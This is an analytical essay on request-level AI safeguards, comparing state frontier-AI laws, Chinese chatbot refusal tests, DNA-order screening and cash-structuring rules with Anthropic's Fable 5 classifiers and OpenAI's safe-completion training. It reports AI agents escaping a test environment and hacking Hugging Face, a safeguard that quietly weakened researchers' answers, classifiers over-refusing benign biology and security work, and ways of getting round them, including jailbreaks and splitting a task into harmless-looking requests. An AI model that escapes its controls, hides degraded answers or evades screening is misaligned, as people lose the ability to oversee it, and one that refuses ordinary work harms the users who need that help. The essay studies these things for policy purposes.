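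SB 53, as enacted, combines regulation of developers with regulation of models. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. These companies must publish a report with each new model, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

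A developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers matters such as risk assessment, security and internal governance. It must summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law therefore covers a developer because of a property of its model, but most of the heavier duties concern how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

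New York has moved towards the same design. The governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) shows that the compute threshold for models remains. The duties in its *Transparency requirements* (2026) follow California's almost word for word.

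New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and to renew the statement every two years. The office that receives these statements is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration is already open, and in November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

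Neither law itself requires anyone to classify a call. But a large developer must follow its own framework, so if the framework commits it to screening requests for signs of weapons work, it must screen them. The developer decides how to do this and how many mistakes to accept. The state can check whether the developer is screening requests without judging any itself.

A developer also doesn't have to know a user's purpose to report an incident, because California's definition depends mostly on the damage. Most incidents count only if they involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, although a model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition leaves out some serious events. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the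 incident was below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

California added to these rules in September 2026 with two laws that set up a system for independent AI auditors, who will examine a company's internal controls. The same month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Illinois also has a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

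These frontier laws are unusual among state AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics surveyed state bills and found that most don't regulate how companies build AI systems. California also regulates some uses of AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September. The law aims to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer knows when it is disciplining or dismissing someone, so the model's provider doesn't have to guess how the model is being used.

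Congress may override some state AI laws. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and their draft would displace state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An earlier draft, described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), would suspend only state laws on AI development. That would probably affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than a state law on how employers dismiss people.

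## Rules for single requests in Chinese AI services, DNA orders and cash payments

California and New York let large AI developers decide whether to screen users' requests. Some other rules require companies to judge requests or transactions one at a time, including China's rules for chatbots and US rules for synthetic DNA orders and cash transactions at banks. All three sets of rules supplement the single judgement, for example by counting repeated violations, checking the customer or making it an offence to split payments.

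### What a Chinese chatbot must refuse or answer

China's current tests for chatbots go back to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, issued by TC260, the country's committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, but one of its purposes is to support the registration of AI services that could shape public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

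The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from promoting terrorism to harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medical information. Much of this is political censorship, but the same testing method would work with a different list.

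To test refusals, a company needs two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks related to socialist values and discrimination. The second contains questions the model should answer on sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Without the second bank, a model could pass by refusing every question that mentioned politics. The company must update both banks at least once a month.

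Under the pass marks TC260 set in 2024, a service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. With 500 questions of each kind, it could wrongly answer 25, wrongly refuse 25 and still pass.

The first figure is a minimum for recall and the second a limit on false positives, but neither determines precision on real traffic. Suppose 100 calls in 100,000 should be refused and a service just meets both requirements. It would refuse 95 of those calls and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct. Real services probably do much better than that, because the second bank consists of questions that models are prone to refuse by mistake, while most real requests are about everyday topics such as homework or dinner.

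A third bank, of at least 2,000 questions, tests what the answers contain. At least 90% of the answers sampled must contain none of the 31 risks. The test uses the model's output before any filter removes or changes it, which may be why the threshold is lower.

All these tests measure content. The tester decides before the test begins whether a question deserves an answer, and the question is not tied to any particular user. A history teacher and a propagandist might both ask how a separatist movement recruited its members, and the test cannot distinguish between them. The standard requires a service to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to produce illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others, so its wording favours a user who disguises his purpose well.

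Some of the 31 risks also depend on facts outside the text. One is disclosing a trade secret. A tester who reads about a glue recipe may not know whether it is secret.

In daily use, a service must check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. If a user enters illegal or unhealthy content many times in a row, or a certain number of times in one day, the company must take measures such as suspending the service for that user. Under the 2025 standard, the company sets these numbers and must announce the rule to its users.

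Counting limits the effect of a single mistake, because a user whose innocent question matches the keyword list once loses an answer but not the account. OpenAI similarly acts against organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests. But the count includes only inputs that the service has recognised as bad, so someone who divides a harmful project into harmless-looking questions has a count of zero, however many he asks.

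### Matching DNA orders to a list

A laboratory can order a piece of DNA by sending a supplier its sequence of units, called nucleotides, and receive the molecule by post. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of American screening in 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that this technology was dual-use. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed software that suppliers could use to screen orders voluntarily.

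The software compares each order with sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. HHS (2023), the US health department's guidance, covers sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, and recommends expanding screening to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as knowledge and methods improve. In EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists asked for this change within 18 months, so that the definition would reflect the hazard of a sequence and not just the organism it came from. Many genes in regulated organisms are harmless, and an unregulated organism may have a dangerous gene.

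A match doesn't show why the customer ordered the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may need the same stretch of a virus as someone who means harm, so suppliers also check the customer. Under the 2024 federal framework, suppliers normally verified that anyone ordering a sequence of concern was a legitimate customer. They could skip this step for sequences that matched the list but posed no known risk (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Checking a customer can establish that a laboratory exists and that the person ordering works there. The separate oversight of risky biological research covers whether the laboratory's project is itself too dangerous.

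The American rules are in the middle of a change. An executive order of 5 May 2025 led federal departments to start revising or replacing the 2024 framework, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main duties:

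- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- A certified supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

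NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening services. Until now the government mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions. A laboratory that breaks the purchasing rule can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The duties take effect in stages, and the policy won't be fully in force until October 2027. As of December 2026, research institutions are still preparing for the purchasing deadlines.

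The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that also sells to federally funded customers may well screen everyone, but one that sells only to buyers without federal money has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into a law early in the next Congress. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from researchers, national security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

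The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). Hopkins thinks rules on access to the US market may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than multilateral diplomacy.

### Orders divided among suppliers

A supplier that judges orders one at a time can miss a dangerous sequence if the customer splits it across orders. The 2024 framework addressed part of this problem. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it would have required suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to check whether pieces bought by one customer, together or in several orders over time, could be assembled into a sequence of concern. The new policy replaced the framework about three weeks after that date.

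Comparing a customer's orders doesn't help if the customer splits them among several suppliers, because each supplier sees only its own part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT makes this criticism of the new policy, though he welcomes it overall, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report on an article in Science. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had recommended either a federal database or a platform through which suppliers could share flagged sequences and customer profiles (ARI, 2025). S. 3741 would go further and require suppliers to detect split orders across companies by methods that protect customers' privacy, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary of the bill.

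The new policy may help a little even without such a law. A verified screening service that works for many suppliers will receive orders from all of them, and it must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. But if a sequence is divided well enough that none of the orders is flagged, nobody will connect the pieces unless somebody compares unflagged orders too.

### Cash over $10,000

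Banks have an easier job because they can add up the amounts of separate transactions. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's office for financial crime. It must also add up the cash transactions in one business day that it knows were made by or on behalf of the same person. It totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately.

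Suppose a florist has $10,500 in cash.

| What she does | Does a bank have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Deposits $10,500 at once | Yes |
| Deposits $6,000 in the morning and $4,500 in the afternoon, at two branches of one bank | Yes, if the bank knows that both deposits are hers |
| Deposits $6,000 on Monday and $4,500 on Tuesday | No |
| Deposits $6,000 at one bank and $4,500 at another on the same day | No |

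The florist may have ordinary reasons for the last two, such as banking each day's takings or having a business account at one bank and a personal account at the other. But if she splits the money to avoid the report, she commits a federal crime called structuring, even if she earned the money honestly and paid tax on it. The prosecutor has to prove that she split the deposit to avoid the report, but not what the money was for.

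Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and came to pay part of it with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different local bank, so no single bank had a transaction to report. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so the government now only has to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

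People can avoid the daily total by spreading their transactions over several days, so banks must also report suspicious activity, generally when it involves at least $5,000. They must file a report if they suspect that the money comes from crime, that the transactions were arranged to avoid reporting, or that they have no apparent lawful purpose and don't fit the customer's usual business. If the florist deposited $9,500 every Monday for eight weeks, no deposit would reach the threshold, but the bank would see $76,000 arriving in suspiciously similar amounts and might ask her about it.

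A pattern of cash deposits can look like evasion and have an innocent explanation, even when the bank knows the exact amounts, the dates and the customer's name. In 2013 the tax authorities seized more than $35,000 from a family grocery in Michigan after a series of deposits below $10,000. The family's insurance covered cash in the shop only up to that amount, so they deposited the cash before it reached the limit. The government eventually returned the money, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that deposits near the $10,000 threshold don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

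### Why requests for help don't add up

Anyone who adds up the florist's two deposits gets $10,500. DNA is more complicated, but software can still test whether several pieces fit together into a sequence on the list. Requests to a model have no unit that can be combined in this way. The woman who asked for a cake recipe, a list of songs and a note to the neighbours was planning a party, but there is no rule for deriving that plan from the three requests. Somebody has to guess at a plan that would explain them, and other plans might explain them just as well.

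A provider could give each call a risk score and add up the scores. The total would depend on how a classifier scored each call and would mean much less than a sum of money. A nursing student who asked forty mildly sensitive questions about medicines could have a higher total than a poisoner who asked two. The Chinese rule avoids this by counting only clear violations, so it misses the poisoner if both his questions look innocent.

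Lists are easier to adapt to AI, but only as lists of topics. A provider can list topics that need extra care, much as NIST will list sequences. But the same request can be reworded, translated or put in a story, so a program that checks requests against the list has to interpret their meaning. The biologists' complaint about lists of organisms also applies here, because a listed topic will include many harmless questions and some dangerous questions will fall under topics nobody listed.

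DNA suppliers can also hold an order for a few days while someone phones the laboratory, and customers may hardly mind, since they already expect to wait for delivery. Chatbot users expect an answer in seconds, so for most calls, a provider that wants to know who is asking has to find out beforehand. This is a reason to check customers once, before giving them sensitive capabilities, instead of at every request.

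The tests are probably the easiest part of these rules to apply to AI calls. NIST can test a screening service on sequences whose correct classification it knows, and a Chinese company can do the same with questions. Either test shows how often a screener misses items on its list and how often it stops harmless ones. But a test of single AI calls has to leave out cases where the right decision depends on who is asking.

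DNA suppliers will have to keep records for eight years, while AI providers may keep calls for a month or not at all. A provider that has deleted the first half of a project can't connect it to the second, so it would need to keep records for longer. Providers would also need to share records, because a user can take one part of a task to ChatGPT and another to Claude, just as Ratzlaf went from bank to bank. FinCEN receives reports from all the banks and can combine information that no single bank has.

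An equivalent office for AI would be much more intrusive. A cash report contains a name, a date and an amount, whereas a few months of conversations may include a person's illnesses, debts and marital problems. The privacy-protecting comparison that S. 3741 proposes for DNA looks feasible because there are definite sequences to compare. Conversations would be harder to compare because two halves of a project may not share a single phrase. Sharing only the calls that a provider has already flagged would be less intrusive but would leave the same gap as the reports on DNA orders.

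A ban on splitting, like the one for cash deposits, could partly apply to AI services. A provider's terms could forbid users from dividing a task to get round its safeguards, and the provider could close an account when it has evidence that someone did. That evidence would usually be weaker than a bank's. The $10,000 threshold is public, so a run of deposits just below it at least suggests that the customer knows the rule. AI safeguards have no comparable threshold, and dividing a large task is normal. The clearest evidence might be a user who is refused the whole task and then asks for its parts. Even that user might be a researcher whose legitimate request was wrongly refused.

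None of these rules works well once the customer owns the equipment. Under the new DNA policy, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. In the article 王 reports on, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that this applies only to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines. Open-weight models are even harder to control, since anyone who has downloaded one can copy it, change it and run it without sending a call to the developer.

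## How Claude Fable 5 sorts requests as they arrive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but only approved partners may use Mythos 5, because its skill at hacking and biology could help people do serious damage. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra classifiers that judge calls as they arrive. Anthropic can check calls this way because customers use the model through a service and can't download it. Most of the public information about these classifiers comes from Anthropic.

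### What the classifiers read

The classifiers are AI systems separate from Fable 5. According to Anthropic's launch post, they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report from the same day, also lists frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models.

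In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover attacks and dual-use work such as looking for vulnerabilities, which defenders do every day. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, so at launch the new classifiers covered most requests on either subject, which is closer to sorting by topic than by risk.

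The cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a larger classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation.

These checks can use more than the latest message, because each call includes the earlier conversation. In one hacking test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The first steps of such a task probably look much like ordinary programming.

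A check on one call can't take account of other sessions. Anthropic therefore announced that it would keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It has since relaxed the rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which describes the September version, eligible customers can have zero data retention until the company introduces a system that stores the records on customers' own infrastructure.

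### Transfer to a weaker model

When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason by default, though its developers can choose to have the request transferred to Opus 4.8. A false positive may therefore give a person in the app a slightly worse answer, but it may stop a program that isn't prepared for a refusal.

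The transfer removes a lot of dangerous ability. In Anthropic's tests on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Someone whose innocent question is transferred still gets an answer from a capable model.

At first, the safeguard for frontier AI development made Fable 5 give worse answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash when researchers read about this in the system card. Users who didn't know that a classifier had fired couldn't report a false positive, and might have relied on a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible two days after the launch (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model too.

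### Complaints from biologists and security researchers

Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes many people who never ask about biology or security, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifiers fire for people who do.

Rob Patro's research group maintains salmon, a program biologists use to measure gene activity from sequencing data. He wanted to rewrite it in another programming language, which is a software engineering task, and had already converted several of the group's other programs with help from older Claude models. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recounts that Fable 5 immediately flagged his detailed plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8.

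Security researchers had similar trouble. Matt Suiche complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that a request for secure code counted as cybersecurity work, although writing secure code is just good practice. He suspected that the classifier reacted to keywords. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that even reading a blog post could trigger it, according to Сизов's *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the same story. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had transferred his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks.

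These are anecdotes from people with a reason to complain. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, is more systematic, though small. The tester asked Fable 5 to answer 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

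The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology questions the tester included, so the pattern across subjects is more informative. The result for computer security counts somewhat against Suiche's theory about keywords, although exam questions ask for facts and Suiche was asking for code. The classifier flagged all 15 high-school biology questions, including the one about giraffes, and these were mistakes if its job is to detect danger but not if its job is to detect high-school biology.

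Anthropic had expected many false positives. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One purpose is to limit jailbreaks, techniques for getting round safeguards. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak may only give access to requests that were harmless anyway.

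The classifiers first became stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

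Anthropic has since loosened them. In August, a rewritten biology classifier reduced transfers by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now get through. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 isn't usable for professional biology research. In September the company reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that the extra safeguards remain in both fields. Anthropic may have lost some business because of the delay. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

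A classifier can also produce fewer false positives by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for recall. Outside tests provide some evidence on cybersecurity. One partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions, so the partner's result is better evidence of resistance to known techniques than to new ones. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a longer malicious task, but not reliably a whole one.

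### How two stages make checking cheap

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity check on a system that the company's own researchers had tested on an earlier model (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what to allow, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples for the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes an earlier version with one classifier for requests and another for answers. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computing power. Because the answer classifier didn't have access to the question, it could miss harmful answers in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the conversation while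 the model is still writing. This made jailbreaks harder to find but required 50% more computing power.

The researchers reduced the computation needed by using a probe. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't get an answer blocked.

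The probe also has to score an answer before it is finished. Two answers may open with the same harmless sentences, but only one becomes dangerous later. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening. The researchers instead weighted each position in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the averaged score and τ is a constant. Positions with high harm scores then dominate the training, so harmless openings have little effect on it.

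If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier built from a small language model reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second classifier at 45%. When the probe wrongly flags an exchange, this usually uses only a little extra computing, because the exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two language-model classifiers do.

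Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
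| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. The rate in the last row is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, so one more would have doubled it. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

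The classifiers in the experiment covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology at launch, so these figures don't apply to Fable 5. They do show that it is practical for a company to check every call, and that on a narrow subject it can do so while refusing about one request in 2,000. False positives can't have been more common than that, since each one is a refusal.

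### Ten million calls

Even a very low false positive rate produces many false positives when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million calls, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe Fable 5 or any other product.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
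|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 10,095, or about 0.94%. More than 99 of every 100 flagged calls are harmless, although the classifier judges 999 of every 1,000 harmless calls correctly. The general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

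where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless calls that the classifier flags.

Catching all 100 harmful calls would barely raise the classifier's precision, to 0.99%. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% instead would raise it to about 1.9%. For half the flagged calls to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 105,000.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the provider does with flagged calls. If a slightly weaker model answers them, one customer in 1,000 gets a worse answer to one question, which seems tolerable if the 95 harmful calls were dangerous enough. Closing an account after a single flag would be much harder to defend, since nearly everyone affected would be innocent. People could review the flagged calls first, but at three minutes each this would take about 500 hours, and reviewers would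 often have to guess the caller's purpose.

Rates per call also look much smaller than rates per session. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of 50 calls would have almost a 5% chance of at least one. In practice false alarms aren't independent, and someone like Patro gets many while a novelist may get none.

### Two people who send the same words

A better classifier could reduce those 10,000 false alarms if the harmless calls differ from the harmful ones, but sometimes they don't.

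Suppose 1,000 people each start a session by asking, in exactly the same words, which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. Of these people, 999 have just bought a puppy, and one wants to poison a neighbour's barking dog.

A classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish between them. If it flags everyone, recall is 100% and precision is 0.1%. If it flags no one, it misses the man with the grudge. If it flags a tenth of them at random, it has a one in ten chance of catching him, and precision is still 0.1% on average. From the text alone, a provider can conclude at most that each sender has a one in 1,000 chance of meaning harm. More training data or a better model may improve that estimate, but can't identify the man.

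Information from outside the call could change the estimate of harm. The estimate might fall if the account belonged to a vet, and it would rise if an earlier session were full of complaints about barking. That is the reason for account reviews and verified access.

A person who wants to hide a harmful purpose can write what an honest person would write. Two real prompts are rarely identical, but the better he imitates an honest request, the closer his call comes to the case of the dog owners. Anthropic gives the same reason for its strict biology safeguards, warning that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

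### When to block without knowing the purpose

A provider doesn't have to know the purpose of a call to decide whether to block it. Let *p* be the probability that the sender means harm, *H* the harm that blocking a harmful sender would prevent, and *B* the benefit that an honest sender would lose. Blocking prevents *pH* of harm on average and costs (1 − *p*)*B* of benefit. So the provider should block when

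*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If one sender in 1,000 means harm, this means blocking when *H* is more than 999 times *B*.

For the poisonous plants, *H* is tiny even if a dog's life is worth a great deal, because the man can find the same list in a library. Refusing would prevent almost no harm and would deny the puppy owners a useful answer, so the model should answer.

Now suppose 1,000 people ask for expert help with a dangerous virus, and again one of them means harm. Each of the 999 honest researchers loses $1,000 worth of time if the model refuses, so blocking everyone is worthwhile when it prevents more than $999,000 of expected harm. If answering would raise the chance of a $10 billion disaster by only one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 million, about ten times that threshold. The provider should therefore block all 1,000 people.

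I think this is the best defence of judging calls one at a time, although it concedes that the classifier can't recognise intent.

 It works because the severity of some content is visible in the text even when the purpose isn't.

Transferring a request to a weaker model makes both *B* and *H* smaller than refusing it would. *B* shrinks because the honest sender loses only the difference between Fable 5's answer and the weaker model's, and *H* shrinks because a harmful sender still gets the weaker model's help. The transfer is worthwhile if the weaker model can handle most honest work but not the most dangerous tasks. Anthropic's Firefox results suggest this is true for hacking.

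The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows *p* or *H* for a virology question, so a provider could justify blocking almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. *B* can also be large. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. If a refusal delayed a drug like that by a year, the loss would be far more than $1,000 and would fall on patients as well as the researcher. The rule also applies to one call at a time, so if someone splits a project into twenty requests, *H* may be too small to justify blocking any of them.

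The rule also doesn't justify blocking the question about giraffes, since answering it couldn't plausibly lead to harm. Anthropic defended its launch policy on practical grounds, saying that its classifier couldn't yet reliably separate such questions from dangerous ones and that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary policy, and the August update suggests that Anthropic meant the policy to be temporary.

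### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) describes a way of training the model itself that is meant to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. Earlier training taught models to comply if a request seemed innocent and to refuse if it seemed malicious, so the result depended on a guess about the user's intent. Safe-completion training judges the content of the answer instead. It rewards the model for being helpful but reduces the reward if the answer breaks the safety policy, with larger reductions for more serious violations. The model can therefore do well by answering in general terms without the dangerous details, or by suggesting a safer alternative.

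One of OpenAI's examples is a request for the electrical calculations needed to light a firework. The sender might be preparing a display or building a bomb. An older model, o3, treated the request as innocent and gave the calculations. GPT-5, which had the new training, left them out and offered general safety advice.

The researchers compared GPT-5 with o3, and two versions of one model that differed in their safety training. In both comparisons, the models with safe-completion training gave safer answers, especially to dual-use prompts, and were more helpful overall. When they did give an unsafe answer, it tended to be less harmful. These are OpenAI's results on its own models. The second comparison is better evidence that the training caused the improvement, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

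In terms of the blocking rule, a partial answer can remove most of *H* while honest users lose only part of *B*. This works if the dangerous part of an answer is a detail that most people don't need. A professional who runs firework displays does need the calculations, and gets less help than before. A partial answer doesn't work for the restaurant review, because the review contains nothing dangerous to leave out.

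OpenAI has used other safeguards besides this training. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and, if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. OpenAI also penalizes repeated high-risk requests, so a user may lose access because of what he keeps asking for, even if each answer he gets is safe.

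## Five biology projects whose purpose could not be established

American scientists and officials have worked for more than twenty years on how to oversee dual-use biology. Reviewers judge whole research projects, normally before the work begins, and look mainly at what an experiment is likely to produce. An AI company receives requests from the middle of such projects, often without the proposal that would explain them. In September 2026 Anthropic described five projects it had investigated using its customers' requests and whatever else it could find out about the customers. It couldn't establish whether anyone meant to do harm in any of the five.

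### What American reviewers judge

Much of the current approach goes back to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the bodies that advise the US government on science. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a pathogen spread more easily or make a vaccine ineffective. A scientist planning one would declare it on a form that her university's biosafety committee already used for genetic engineering. The National Academies wanted the committee to review the experiment early, because scientists discuss their work with colleagues and present preliminary results long before they publish.

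Later rules also judge experiments by their expected results, but they differ on who reviews a project and which organisms count.

| | What reviewers judge | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 proposal | Whether the experiment belongs to one of seven classes | The scientist, a committee at the institution, and a national committee for hard cases | Before the work starts, and again at publication |
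| 2024 policy | The agent, the expected result and the threat it could pose | The scientist, the institution, the funding agency and, for the most serious work, the agency's department | Before funding, and throughout the project |
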